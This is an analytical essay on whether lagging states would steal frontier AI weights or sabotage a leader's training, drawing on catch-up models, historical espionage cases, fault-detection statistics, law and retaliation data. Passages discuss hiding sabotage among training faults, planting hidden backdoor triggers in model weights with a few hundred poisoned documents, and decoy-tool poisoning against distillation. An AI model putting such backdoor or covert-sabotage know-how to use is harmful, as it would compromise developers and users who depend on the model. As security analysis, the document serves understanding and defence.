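A state with fewer chips and researchers gets a very different result. The table adds a weak state that has the same distance to go but covers 0.25 units a month, or 0.5 with the stolen model.

| | Stronger lagging state | Weaker lagging state |
|---|---|---|
| Pace before theft, units a month | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| Pace after theft, units a month | 2 | 0.5 |
| Months late without theft | 8 | 68 |
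| Months late with theft | 3 | 21 |
| Months that theft saves | 5 | 47 |

Theft saves the weaker state almost four years, far more than it saves the stronger one, but the weaker state still finishes 21 months after the leader. If the leader could use those months to make itself unassailable, the theft would leave the weaker state no safer. A state that matched the leader's pace after the theft would still finish a month late, because it would spend a month getting the copy to work. To finish level, it would have to move faster than the leader, at 4 units a month. Theft alone is therefore enough only for a state that can nearly match the leader's pace once it has the model and can tolerate finishing slightly late.

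A state with no AI project of its own never reaches the threshold, even if it steals the weights. It can only try to keep the leader from reaching the threshold or bargain over it, which is why Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage. But the weaker state in the table needs a halt of 68 months just to draw level, and a state with no project would have to stop the leader permanently. Nobody has shown that covert sabotage can do anything like that. An agreed limit on everyone's AI would suit these states better, if they had anything to offer in exchange.

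A game-theoretic model of the race suggests that theft could make such an agreement harder to reach. In the preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a frontrunner and a laggard each choose between pausing and racing to superintelligence at a 15% risk of catastrophe. The choice depends on the gap between them, the value of winning, the harm from losing control of the AI, and how uncertain they are about what it takes to build superintelligence. If both think the harm would be great enough, both pause. If they fear it less, they tend to race, especially when they are almost level, because skimping on safety is then most likely to decide who wins. At levels of fear in between, the frontrunner sometimes pauses while the laggard races on in the hope of overtaking it.

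This model does not include theft or sabotage, but a successful theft would bring the two states closer to equality, where the temptation to race is greatest. A lagging state that hoped to negotiate a pause might therefore damage its chances by stealing the leader's weights first. It might also expect better terms from a leader that was no longer far ahead, a possibility the model does not cover.

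### When the leader speeds up

The leader in the example moves at a steady 3 units a month, but AI that speeds up AI research would make the leader accelerate. If the leader moved at 6 units a month from the start, it would reach the threshold in two months. Theft would still save the stronger lagging state five months, because the formula does not include the leader's pace. But that state would reach the threshold five months after the leader instead of three.

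The stolen model also goes out of date sooner. If the leader advances 3 units a month, it is 3 units ahead by the time the copy is working. Its lead then grows by only one unit a month, so the gap returns to its original 6 in the fourth month. If the leader advances 6 units a month, the gap is already back to 6 when the copy starts working, so the thief is never closer to the leader than when it began. The theft still helps, because the gap would otherwise have been 10.5.

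A faster leader, by contrast, loses more research in each month of delay. A month's halt deprives the leader of 3 units of research in the first case and 6 in the second. At the multiplier of 25 that OpenBrain reaches in *AI 2027*, it would lose more than two years of unaided human research. The saboteur does not gain this research. It still moves at its own pace during the halt, and after a theft it needs a five-month halt to catch up in the second case, compared with three months in the first. But if a government is most afraid of how far ahead the leader will get, sabotage becomes more attractive relative to theft as the leader speeds up.

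Epoch AI finds that the total computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If the computing power a lagging state buys or makes grows more slowly than that, the same stolen model will give it a smaller fraction of the leader's research speed each year.

However, the leader may not keep accelerating. *AI 2027* points out that speeding up research also uses up the available discoveries sooner. If human researchers would hit hard limits after five to ten years, AI that made research 100 times faster would hit them after about 18 to 37 days. The leader would then stop pulling away. The lagging state could reach the same level later, through theft or its own work, but it would have to get through the interval safely.

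### What atomic spies saved the Soviet Union

The Soviet Union faced a similar problem in the 1940s, when it was behind in developing a weapon that seemed likely to decide the balance of power. Its spies obtained much secret information about American and British work on the atomic bomb, including the bomb's components and important dimensions. The main beneficiary was Igor Kurchatov, who became scientific director of the Soviet programme in 1942. He wrote to a Communist Party official that espionage had given his scientists very important guidelines for their research.

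According to Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), the historian David Holloway believes that the stolen secrets cut months or even years from the Soviet atomic programme. The range is wide even though this is one of the most closely studied thefts in history. Like estimates of the delay Stuxnet caused, it depends on guessing how fast the programme would have gone otherwise.

For most of the war, the Soviet Union could do little with what its spies found. The New York Review of Books describes slow progress, with few working particle accelerators and very little uranium. The British had ideas for a reactor that used heavy water, but Soviet scientists had too little of it. Copying the graphite reactor that Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 would have taken much more uranium than they could obtain.

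The Soviet bomb programme changed drastically only in the summer of 1945, after the American bombs had shown that the weapon worked. Stalin then gave it whatever people, materials and factories it needed. The Soviets tested their first bomb, closely modelled on the American plutonium design, in August 1949. Their crash programme had much of the design from the start, but it still took longer than the Manhattan Project, which had taken about three years.

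Uranium supplies and industrial capacity limited the pace of the Soviet bomb project, as chips would limit a lagging state's progress in AI. In the formula's terms, spying reduced the distance Soviet scientists had to cover by their own research, but *a* was still several years because the country was not ready to use what it had. The comparison understates an AI thief's difficulty in one way. Soviet mines and factories only had to produce enough for a bomb, while a state with a stolen model needs enough chips to keep up with a leader who keeps buying more.

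In another way, the Soviet case is reassuring for the state that is behind. The American nuclear monopoly lasted about 49 months, from the Trinity test of 16 July 1945, where Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* starts its count, until the first Soviet test. That lag was more than twice as long as the weaker state's lag after its theft in the example, yet the Soviet Union survived. The United States did not use its monopoly to disarm the Soviet Union, partly because it had few bombs at first. Deterrence theorists fear that a state with superintelligence would have both the means and the motive to act in less time.

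### Why stolen designs do less than they used to

Successes like these may be a poor guide to the present. Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that states can no longer copy advanced weapons as easily as they did in the first half of the twentieth century. Many scholars of international relations assume a latecomer has an advantage because it avoids the leader's costs and mistakes. Gilli and Gilli think this holds only if the latecomer can easily build the skills and facilities it needs to use foreign designs, and if the leader's know-how spreads quickly.

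Both conditions held before the First World War. Germany soon matched the *Dreadnought*, the British battleship that made earlier ones obsolete. Japan relied mostly on British-built warships in 1905, but by 1912–13 it was commissioning battleships larger and faster than their British counterparts. An industrial country could make advanced weapons with much the same tools and workers it used for civilian goods.

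Weapons have since become far more complex. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 used 1,000 lines of software, and the F-35 of 2015 used 5.6 million. Each added part can interfere with the others, so small errors can ruin the whole weapon. Three screws that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can make a stealth aircraft visible to radar.

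A state needs specialised laboratories, tools and workers to use a stolen design. The Soviet Union learned from the John Walker spy ring how the United States made its quiet submarine propellers, but could not use the information at first because its milling machines were not accurate enough. Soviet engineers had a similar problem when they tried to copy Concorde, the Anglo-French supersonic airliner, from stolen plans.

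Much of the relevant knowledge is also tacit, meaning people learn it by experience and cannot fully write it down. Even its owner can lose it. In The Washington Post's *Is China's Cyberespionage a Military Game-Changer?* (2019), Gilli and Gilli give the example of Fogbank, a material in the warheads of American Trident missiles. When the United States needed more, the people who had made it in the 1980s had left without recording every detail. Reproducing it took more than ten years and $69 million.

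China tried to match the American F-22 stealth fighter with its J-20, helped by foreign investment, trade and an enormous programme of cyber espionage. In the interview *Why China Can't Steal Its Way to Military Technological Superiority* (Gady, 2019), Mauro Gilli estimated that China had spent more than $20 billion on aircraft engines in a decade, and said that its most advanced engine still exploded in ground tests. China has since flown J-20s with its own engines, so this evidence shows a long delay rather than a permanent barrier.

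Some political scientists told Gilli and Gilli that a state with enough political will finds a way to catch up. Mauro Gilli answered that some skills take years to learn, however much a government wants them. Robert Farley objected that China may trail the United States in stealth but is ahead of every other country. The two brothers acknowledge this in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019). Farley's point matters for an AI race because a lagging state may only need to be a close second.

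Complexity may also explain less of the difficulty of imitation than Gilli and Gilli suggest. The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) points out that export controls and intellectual property law also slow imitators down, and that Gilli and Gilli say little about the legal arms trade, through which states acquire a good deal of technology. Export controls are clearly part of what slows imitators in AI chips. MITRE's *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022) attributes most of the Chinese military's current capabilities to absorbing foreign technology, although it too notes that advanced technology is hard to copy.

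These positions can be reconciled, because copying can bring a state a long way and still leave it behind the leader in the most demanding technologies. Gilli and Gilli themselves think stolen data helps most when a country is "almost there", with one or a few problems left to solve. The final stages can be very expensive. Engineers on the F-117 stealth aircraft estimated that the last 10% of the work accounted for 40% of the cost. So the states that gain most from a theft are those that could almost have built the technology themselves. For AI, this suggests that China would gain more than states with no strong developer.

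### Whether weights are easier to use than a blueprint

A stolen weights file is a large part of the finished product, and the thief can make as many exact copies of the model as it likes. Someone who steals the plans of a jet engine, by contrast, still has to cast the blades and drill the cooling holes. Small imperfections also matter less in a model than in an engine. If engineers adapt a model badly to unfamiliar chips, it will probably run slowly or give somewhat worse answers, and they can keep using it while they look for the fault.

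Tacit knowledge is also less of an obstacle to stealing weights. Gilli and Gilli quote Ashton Carter, a former US defense secretary, and his co-authors as saying that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen". But training stores in a model's weights much that people cannot write down. No engineer could explain in words everything that lets a model find a subtle bug in a program, but the weights contain it, and they work as well for the thief as for the developer.

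The thief needs chips to run the stolen model, just as the Soviet propeller makers needed the milling machines they lacked. It also needs software to run the model efficiently across many chips, and programs that let the model search files, run code and carry out long tasks. An experienced Chinese developer already has its own versions of this software. A country that has never run a large model would have to learn how, and might take much longer than the month in the example.

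Building the next model is more like building a jet engine, because it takes judgement that a thief cannot learn from the weights. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (2024) argues more generally that foreign innovations are hard to absorb without tacit knowledge from where they originated. China's developers already have much of this knowledge from their own work, since they train models only months behind the best.

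A model that does AI research may be able to supply some of what is missing. Andrea Gilli told Gady that a state can no longer obtain a foreign technology by kidnapping one key engineer, because the knowledge is spread over too many people. A stolen research model is a little like that engineer, but the thief can run as many copies as its chips allow. The copies would be more useful if the developer had trained the model on its internal documents, in which case Banerjee thinks a thief could extract trade secrets.

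The leader's model weights will become more valuable to steal as AI takes over more of the leader's research, but using them fully will also take more chips. If Epoch's forecasts for Huawei are right, China will be less able to do so in 2028, relative to the United States, than it was in 2026. This gives China a reason to steal sooner, even if waiting would get it a better model.

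## How each operation is detected, and what detection costs the attacker

A developer that discovers a theft on the day it happens still can't get the copy back. If it discovers hidden sabotage, it can repair the fault and return to a sound saved version, and the attacker loses most of what it hoped to gain. Staying hidden is therefore much more important to a covert saboteur than to a thief. An explosion at a data centre is obvious at once, though the culprit may not be.

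### Noticing a theft

Copying a frontier model means moving terabytes of data, which is unusual enough for a developer to watch for. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain notices the theft of Agent-2 the same morning, too late to stop it. Real thefts may take longer to detect. At his January 2025 security session, Dean asked ten people to estimate the chance that the US government would find out within a month if a state stole frontier weights in 2027. Their estimates averaged 46.9%. Dean raised this slightly for the scenario because he expected the government to be more involved with AI companies by then.

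Ten answers are too few to justify reporting the average to a decimal place. Dean published only the average, but if individual answers typically differed from it by 30 percentage points, another ten people from the same field could easily have averaged 35% or 60%. A larger poll would help only a little, because specialists learn from thefts that somebody discovers and have no good way of knowing how many go unnoticed. The poll supports little more than the view that a theft might stay secret for a month, but the thief can't rely on it.

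The same people doubted that discovering a theft would quickly end the thief's access. They gave a 32.8% chance that the government would urgently raise security to SL5 within six months of learning that China had stolen a very capable hacking model.

Detection costs a thief most while the copying is still going on, because half a weights file is close to worthless. This is why limits on how fast data can leave a network are so useful. They can turn a theft that takes hours into one that takes months, so that an alarm comes in time. If a slow theft ran a 47% risk of discovery each month, it would have only about a 15% chance of lasting three months. (The poll asked about a theft that had already succeeded, so the real risk during a slow one could be quite different.)

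### Faults in ordinary training runs

Large training runs break down often, which gives a saboteur some cover. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) has the newest detailed figures, from a Meta training job on about 32,000 chips. The job had 2.3 unexpected interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, or about nine a day at the usual eight chips per server. Hardware problems caused 78% of them. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that Meta's earlier Llama 3 run had 419 interruptions in 54 days on half as many chips. The rate per chip has therefore fallen by about 40%.

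Bigger clusters fail more often. Salpekar and colleagues estimate one failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 chips, while *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) puts it at about 30 minutes. Scaled up to that size, the Llama 3 rate also gives one failure about every 30 minutes, and Meta's newer rate gives one about every 50. The 18-minute estimate implies more frequent failures than either scaled rate, perhaps because failures per chip rise as clusters grow.

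Crashes are nevertheless poor cover for sabotage. Meta's software handles most of them automatically, and at 32,000 chips they waste only 3% to 5% of the company's computing time. A saboteur who doubled the number of crashes would slow the run by about another 3% to 5%, and engineers would surely notice the change. They can also usually find the cause of a crash. Meta listed only seven of the 678 interruptions as unexplained, and when it deliberately caused about 1,500 failures to test its diagnostic software, the software identified the right server 97.8% of the time. A larger cluster would offer better cover, since at 100,000 chips failures would waste more than half the computing time with Meta's older recovery method and about a fifth with its new one.

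Errors that don't stop a run are harder to trace. In silent data corruption, a chip produces a wrong number without reporting a fault. Google estimated that this happened every week or two during Gemini's training, according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026). Silent corruption and other numerical problems caused 37 of Meta's interruptions. Engineers traced all 37 to seven servers, but individual investigations took several hours to several days. In one case, the fault had damaged 32 of two trillion weights.

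Other faults only slow the work down. *MCCL* (2026) reports that slowdowns caused by network congestion last 72 minutes on average, and that hardware faults can last much longer. Over three months, a monitoring system at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, recorded 38,236 failures that produced an explicit error signal and 5,948 that did not. It found the hidden ones by looking for sudden jumps in training metrics, by which time the fault was already affecting the model.

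Such a jump can have many innocent explanations. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) lists the model's design, the quality of the data and the settings of the training run as causes, and calls hardware faults an underexplored one. Most engineers would consider all of these before sabotage.

Going by Meta's figures, this confusion might protect a saboteur for a few days. The figures leave out cases that nobody solves, where the protection could last far longer. But developers are building better tools to catch innocent faults, and some of these tools will also catch sabotage. Meta now repeats the same piece of training on different servers and compares the results. To delay a rival by several months, a lagging state would have to find a fault that escapes such checks for that long, or keep introducing new ones.

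### Two decades of fast16

A case from outside AI suggests that very skilled attackers can stay hidden for years. SentinelOne's *fast16* (2026) describes a program, built in 2005, that secretly changed the results of engineering calculations. Somebody uploaded a copy to VirusTotal, a website that checks suspicious files with many antivirus products, in 2017. Almost none of those products recognised it as harmful, even in 2026. Symantec's *Fast16* (May 2026) found that the program interfered with simulations of nuclear detonations. David Albright, a physicist who studies nuclear proliferation, thinks the target was Iran, but he can't rule out North Korea or Syria.

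Fast16 stayed out of public view for two decades, but its victims may have realised much sooner that something was wrong. Zetter Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* says it is unclear whether they ever found it. Symantec noticed that the attackers had adapted fast16 to as many as ten versions of the simulation software, and had apparently added support for an older version after a newer one. This may be because the engineers saw strange results, blamed the newer version and went back to the older one.

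Symantec thinks fast16 probably slowed the weapons programme, but nobody has published a measurement of the delay. The dates in the files show when somebody built the malware, which may be well before anyone used it, and the part that did the damage does not run on Windows 7 or later. So fast16 was probably useful for a much shorter time than it stayed secret.

Analysts also disagree about its history. SentinelOne places it at least five years before Stuxnet, while Zetter Zero Day argues that the same campaign produced both at about the same time. Antiy's *A "Psychological Warfare" to Show Off Cyber Capabilities*, a security company's report first written in Chinese, treats the disclosure as a display of power. Even if Antiy is right about the motive for the disclosure, Symantec was able to determine what the code did by examining it.

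An AI developer should find this kind of deception easier to discover than nuclear engineers did. Albright believes Iran was relying on computer simulations because it had stopped physical tests, so its engineers had little to check the results against. A developer can test its model directly and compare it with earlier ones. Engineers in 2005 also trusted their computers more than anyone would now. SentinelOne notes that repeating a calculation on a separate system would have exposed the fraud, and fast16 spread through the victim's network partly to make such exposure less likely.

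Sabotage may still benefit the attacker after the developer discovers it. After Stuxnet became public, Iranian engineers had reason to suspect sabotage whenever equipment misbehaved (Zetter Zero Day). A developer that found one planted fault might likewise spend weeks rechecking sound work. The attacker can't rely on this, because the discovery would also give the developer a reason to improve its security.

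### Working out who did it

It can be unclear who carried out even a very visible attack. Explosions broke the Nord Stream gas pipelines under the Baltic Sea in September 2022. Seismologists recorded the blasts the same day, but police did not arrest a suspect until August 2025.

The best clue to who built fast16 comes from hacking tools stolen from the US National Security Agency, which a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published in 2017. The tools included a list of programs that the agency's hackers might find already running on a target's computers, so that the hackers could avoid interfering with another state's operation. The note beside fast16 was "Nothing to see here – carry on". This suggests that the United States or a friendly state built it, but doesn't establish which.

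Governments can act on less evidence than a court would need. Few states could steal a frontier model, and fewer have enough chips to benefit much from it, so the victim of a weight theft would start with a short list of suspects. A sudden improvement in the thief's models might also expose it later. Sabotage leaves more suspects, since it can benefit any rival, including one with hardly any chips.

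AI-run intrusions may make attribution harder. Investigators often recognise hackers by their habits, such as the tools they reuse and the hours they keep, and an AI agent that works around the clock with common tools has fewer such habits. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) describes an attack in July 2026 in which up to eight agents worked for four days against Taiwanese government networks. They mapped 21 systems, got into at least 85 accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records. Dream, the Israeli company that reported the attack, could not tell which AI model the agents used. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed an AI-run intrusion but did not name an attacker.

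Investigators learn more when an attacker uses a model that its developer controls, because the developer has records of how the model was used. Lohn describes an earlier series of intrusions in which a Chinese attacker combined about twenty AI models, each assigned a different task. The attacker used Anthropic's models, and Anthropic reported it. An attacker that runs a downloaded model on its own computers gives the developer no such records, and Lee complains that Chinese developers do not report criminal use of their models. A stolen frontier model would give a state the same privacy and more hacking capability.

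Lee's own examples also give some reason for caution. The Taiwanese security company TeamT5 linked a rise in attacks to Chinese state-affiliated groups even though the groups had handed much of the work to DeepSeek and other open models. Attribution was also slow before AI agents existed. In August 2026, the US Justice Department seized the domains of one group of Chinese contractors, which had been operating since 2018.

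Doubt about the culprit protects a saboteur, but it also endangers states that had no part in the sabotage. A leading state that expects sabotage may blame its closest rival for a chip fault or someone else's attack. A lagging state that has only spied could then face retaliation for sabotage it didn't commit.

### What using a foothold costs

Spying, theft and sabotage can all start from the same secret access to a rival's systems or staff. A spy who reads research plans gives investigators little to notice. If the same spy helps to copy a weights file or spoil a training run, the investigation that follows may expose the spy. A state that steals weights therefore risks losing all the secrets that the same access could have supplied later. This is one reason the spies in *AI 2027* expect to steal weights "perhaps only once".

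A simple calculation suggests when to wait. Suppose a theft would save a lagging state *T* months, another month of spying would save it *s* months, and it has a chance *h* of losing its foothold during that month. Leaving out any improvement in the model it could steal later, the state should keep spying for now only if

**s > h × T**

If the theft is worth five months of work and another month of spying carries a 5% risk of losing the chance to steal the model, that month has to save about a week of work to justify the wait. In Dean's forecast, China loses all but three of its 20 sources at OpenBrain in four months, or about 38% a month. If the risk were that high, one month's secrets would have to save nearly two months of work. A state with 20 sources could lose several and still steal the model, but one that depends on a single source should act quickly once the developer starts restricting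 access.

| Order | What the attacker gains | What it gives up or risks |
|---|---|---|
| Keep spying | A steady supply of secrets and warning of the rival's plans | The model itself, any delay, and perhaps the foothold before it is of use |
| Steal, then sabotage | A working model, then more time to use it | Future secrets and an unprepared victim |
| Sabotage, then steal | An early delay | Probably the chance to steal, and the quality of what it steals |

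Continued spying suits a state that has the engineers and chips to apply what it learns. It also lets the state steal the weights or sabotage training later, as long as it still has access. Its main weakness is that the developer may cut off that access while routinely tightening security, without knowing there was a spy.

A state may plan to steal the leader's model and then sabotage the leader's training, because a delay is worth more to a state that already has the model. But after a successful theft, it may decide that sabotage is not worth the risk. If the victim discovers the theft, it will tighten its security, as OpenBrain does, and be looking for intruders when the sabotage begins. If the victim has not noticed the theft, a suspicious fault in its training could start the investigation that reveals it.

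Sabotaging first makes most sense for a state that could not use a stolen model, or one that thinks its rival is only weeks from a dangerous advance. For any other state, successful sabotage delays the best model it could steal and may leave that model damaged.

The attackers behind fast16 seem to have spied on their victims while sabotaging them. They kept adapting the program whenever the victims' engineers changed software versions, so Symantec's researchers suspect that they were receiving fresh intelligence about the changes. If so, the sabotage depended on spying, and the attackers would have had trouble keeping the program up to date if the victims had found the spies.

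A state with several footholds could keep separate ones for theft and sabotage. But a developer that finds one intruder will look for others, so an investigation might expose both operations. One agency's sabotage could also expose another agency's best source, or an ally's. The NSA's list was meant to prevent that sort of accident.

### Traps for thieves

A victim that discovers spies can leave them in place and feed them bad material. The best-known example is the Farewell affair, which began in 1981 when Vladimir Vetrov, an officer in the part of the KGB that collected foreign technology, started passing thousands of documents to French intelligence, which gave him the code name Farewell. The documents listed what the Soviet Union had stolen and what it still wanted. France shared them with the United States. Gus Weiss, an official at the National Security Council, proposed that American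 agencies alter items on the KGB's list so that they would fail later, then let the KGB obtain them. In *The Farewell Dossier* (1996), Weiss wrote that flawed chips had reached Soviet military equipment and that defective plans had disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory.

The most famous and most doubtful part of the story comes from Thomas Reed, a former US Air Force secretary, who claimed in his memoir *At the Abyss* (2004) that doctored control software caused an enormous explosion on a Siberian gas pipeline in 1982. A former KGB officer from the region denied it, and no public record from the time confirms it. Weiss mentioned flawed turbines on a gas pipeline, but no explosion.

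Accounts also conflict over whether the Soviets discovered the deception. Weiss said they never did, while the columnist William Safire wrote in 2004 that they came to suspect all the software they had stolen. An undetected trap spoils whatever the thief builds with the stolen goods, but discovery would also help the saboteur, because it makes the thief afraid to use even the goods that work. Most of the public evidence for either outcome comes from Americans who took part in the operation or admired it.

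Lohn testified that Anthropic had been using something similar against AI companies that copied its product, and that leaked code contained a routine for poisoning their models. Anthropic did accidentally publish the code of Claude Code, its programming assistant, as Nolan (2026) reported on 31 March in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*. Lohn based the poisoning claim on an outside developer's reading of that code, which supports a narrower claim.

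According to that developer, alex000kim (2026), the code contained a switch that made Anthropic's servers add descriptions of nonexistent tools to a session. Anyone recording the session to train another model would also record these decoys. The code does not show how often Anthropic turned the switch on, or whether the decoys ever spoiled anyone's model. alex000kim thought a serious copyist could get around the switch and that Anthropic's real protection was probably legal. The switch was a defence against distillation and would not affect a stolen weights file.

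The stolen weights might still contain a trap. Lohn cites research in which as few as 250 documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in a model. The thief could test its copy for months without finding the phrase or situation that activates the trigger. It could also train the model further to weaken any trigger, but it would not know whether this had worked.

A trap in the real weights could also harm the developer, which uses the same model for its own research and might set the trap off by accident. A separate decoy file would avoid that danger, but a thief with a source on the staff could ask which file the researchers use. That gives a lagging state another reason to keep a spy in place after a theft. Instead of planting a trap, the developer might prefer to claim after the theft that the stolen model contained one. The claim would take almost no effort and the thief could not disprove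 it, though the thief would know that the developer had a strong reason to lie.

The harm this doubt does to the thief depends on how it uses the model. If it uses the model to find software flaws, it can check each one by trying to exploit it. Automated AI research is much harder to check, because thousands of copies may be writing code faster than people can read it, and a hidden fault could pass into the next model. Such research would also do the most to help a lagging state catch up. If a theft would save five months but the thief spends two extra months testing the model before trusting it with research, the theft saves only three.

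## How states have answered theft and sabotage

States have mostly tolerated the theft of ordinary secrets more readily than ordinary sabotage. Most comparisons of the two assume that a government would also tolerate theft more readily if it discovered an operation against its AI industry and decided who was responsible, since great powers have always spied on each other and have seldom gone to war over it. But the government might be much less tolerant of the theft of a model that it expects to decide the balance of power, and it might prefer to repair a sabotaged training run without telling anyone.

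### What international law forbids

The best-known guide to how international law applies to hacking between states is the Tallinn Manual 2.0, a non-binding document that a group of legal experts published in 2017. Cyber Law Toolkit's *Peacetime cyber espionage* explains that, according to the Manual, peacetime cyber espionage by a state does not in itself violate international law, although the method might. The United States takes a similar view, because no treaty forbids espionage and many states practise it. Copying a model's weights would still be a crime under the victim's own law, so a government can prosecute foreign hackers for the same acts its own hackers commit abroad.

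According to the Cyber Law Toolkit, most of the Manual's experts thought that an espionage purpose does not make an otherwise illegal operation legal, while a minority would allow some exceptions. France takes a stricter view, quoted in the Toolkit's *Scenario 01*, that a state breaches another's sovereignty as soon as it enters that state's computer systems without permission, which would make stealing weights unlawful from the first intrusion. Iran has argued much the same.

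Sabotage is legally much more serious if it counts as a use of force, which the United Nations Charter prohibits. Cyber Law Toolkit's *Scenario 17* describes an emerging consensus that a cyberattack is a use of force if it causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, physical damage, injury or death. Harold Koh, a former legal adviser to the US State Department, gave the examples of triggering a nuclear meltdown and opening a dam. A missile strike on a data centre would qualify, and malware that wrecked the cooling system and burned out the chips probably would too.

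A corrupted training run doesn't damage chips or hurt anyone, but it may waste months of the developer's computing. Cyber Law Toolkit's *Scenario 05* describes a fairly similar hypothetical case, in which malware deletes companies' data and leaves their computers unusable. Most of the companies recover from backups at substantial cost, much as a developer would return to a saved version of its model. Governments have not agreed on how to treat such cases. Denmark's published position, in the Cyber Policy Portal, is that a loss of functionality may violate sovereignty, depending on its nature, scale and effects. Even that may not cover a corrupted run, because the computers still work normally while they train a bad model.

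The classification affects what the victim may do in return. A state whose sovereignty has been breached may take proportionate countermeasures, but it may use force in self-defence only in response to an armed attack. In law, hidden interference with a training run is closer to theft than to a missile strike. A state that bombed a data centre in response to theft or hidden sabotage would have a weak legal case, though a government that thought its survival was at stake might do so anyway.

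### How often rivals hit back

Lawyers can only tell a lagging state what its victim would be allowed to do. *The Myth of the Cyber Offense* (Valeriano and Jensen, 2019) provides evidence of what victims have done. It counts 272 publicly documented cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2016 and sorts them into espionage, disruption (low-level harassment, such as flooding a website with traffic) and degradation, which damages or destroys part of the target's networks or operations, as Stuxnet did. Stealing weights would be espionage, and corrupting a training run would be degradation. The paper also records whether the victim retaliated with its own cyber operation within a year, and rates the severity of that retaliation on a ten-point scale, where scores of 7 or more imply sustained national damage and death.

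| Type of operation | Number | Share of total | Drew cyber retaliation | Drew retaliation of severity 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage | 148 | 54.4% | 27.7% | 14.9% |
| Disruption | 89 | 32.7% | 33.7% | 7.9% |
| Degradation | 35 | 12.9% | 48.6% | 17.1% |

Victims retaliated against about half of the degradation operations and just over a quarter of the espionage operations. The sample includes only 35 degradation operations, so the underlying rate of retaliation against them could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to nearly two-thirds. Even so, the figures suggest that theft is safer than sabotage.

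Spying has much less of an advantage in the last column. A spy was less likely than a saboteur to face any retaliation, but almost as likely to face the more severe kind. Valeriano and Jensen attribute 25 of the 35 severe responses to the United States, which was answering repeated Russian and Chinese hacking. The Americans preferred to wait inside their rivals' networks, gather intelligence and strike specific threats. A Chinese agency that stole weights from an American developer would provoke the government with the longest record of retaliating.

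No retaliation scored above 6 for severity, and it was rarely more severe than the operation that provoked it. Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace* describes a later version of the same dataset, which has 433 incidents up to 2020. Espionage makes up 61% of them, disruption 28% and degradation 10.7%, and again none scores above 6. The victim made a political concession in only 2.8% of the incidents. This low rate is discouraging for a state that hopes, as supporters of MAIM do, that sabotage will persuade the leading state to slow down.

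These counts include only operations that somebody discovered and traced to a state, so they miss the most successful sabotage. States may also save degradation for their worst enemies, in which case some of the retaliation reflects existing hostility more than the operation itself. And the table leaves out retaliation by means other than hacking. Albania, for example, expelled Iran's diplomats and considered invoking NATO's mutual defence clause after a destructive Iranian cyberattack in 2022.

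Individual cases suggest that states respond to sabotage with restraint, but sometimes retaliate. Valeriano and Jensen describe American cyber operations under President Obama that tried to spoil North Korea's missile tests. The operations neither stopped the missile programme nor led to escalation. Iran's response to Stuxnet probably did more damage. In 2012 hackers linked to Iran disrupted the websites of American banks and wiped tens of thousands of computers at Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, and American officials thought that revenge was part of the motive. But North Korea and Iran were both much weaker than the United States, so a lagging state that sabotaged an American company would be attacking an opponent with many more ways to respond.

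### Restraint in war games and surveys

American officials have been reluctant to answer cyberattacks in war games. Schneider's *What War Games Tell Us About the Use of Cyber Weapons* compares six games that the US Naval War College ran between 2011 and 2016, each with 150 to 200 government experts and senior leaders as players. They could use any instrument of national power to resolve a crisis. Their opponents launched large cyberattacks, some with effects in allied countries comparable to those of nuclear weapons. No American team responded to the cyberattacks in any of the games, even though the organisers told the players who was responsible, which should have made retaliation easier.

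The teams were nearly as cautious about using cyberattacks themselves. In five of the games, they used them only after conventional weapons had caused destruction, and they were more willing to put nuclear forces on alert than to launch cyberattacks. In the sixth, a team whose leader was unusually willing to take risks launched cyberattacks on civilian and military targets early, then followed with a large conventional offensive. Six games are a small sample, but the sixth suggests that a change of leader could matter as much as anything the attacker does.

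Ordinary Americans are also less willing to support military retaliation for a cyberattack than for a bombing. Shortly before the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider, who wrote the war-game study, described a survey experiment for Good Authority, a political science website. Almost 1,100 Americans each read about an attack on critical infrastructure, which varied in its method and consequences. When a cyberattack killed thousands of people, 42% supported airstrikes in return, compared with 55% for a conventional attack that did the same damage and 62% for a nuclear attack.

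Kreps and Schneider concluded that the public would regard nuclear retaliation for a cyberattack as excessive, so rivals might not believe a threat to retaliate that way. This weakens Wildeford and Delaney's suggestion that fear of a nuclear response would deter China from sabotaging American AI. However, 42% support for bombing another country is high. The respondents came from an online labour market, which does not represent the population well, and none of them had lived through a cyberattack that killed thousands.

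A smaller survey of 800 people found even less support for retaliation. According to The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018), about 52% chose to de-escalate, 30% wanted a mild diplomatic or economic response, and 18% preferred to escalate with offensive action. In related war games, players representing Beijing tended to wait, gather more intelligence and lobby diplomatically.

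A cyberattack that kills no one can still make the public want retaliation if it does enough economic damage. In *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace*, Leal and Musgrave (2023) found that Americans support retaliating in kind. Their respondents thought billions of dollars of economic damage deserved the same retaliation as several deaths, according to The World's *Ladder theory part II* (2022). Ruining a training run could do enough economic damage to produce that reaction. The attacker's stated reason made less difference, as did whether the target was a business, a hospital or the military. So a state that explained its sabotage as self-defence against a rival's superintelligence, as Hendrycks and Khoja would, might not win much sympathy from voters in the targeted country.

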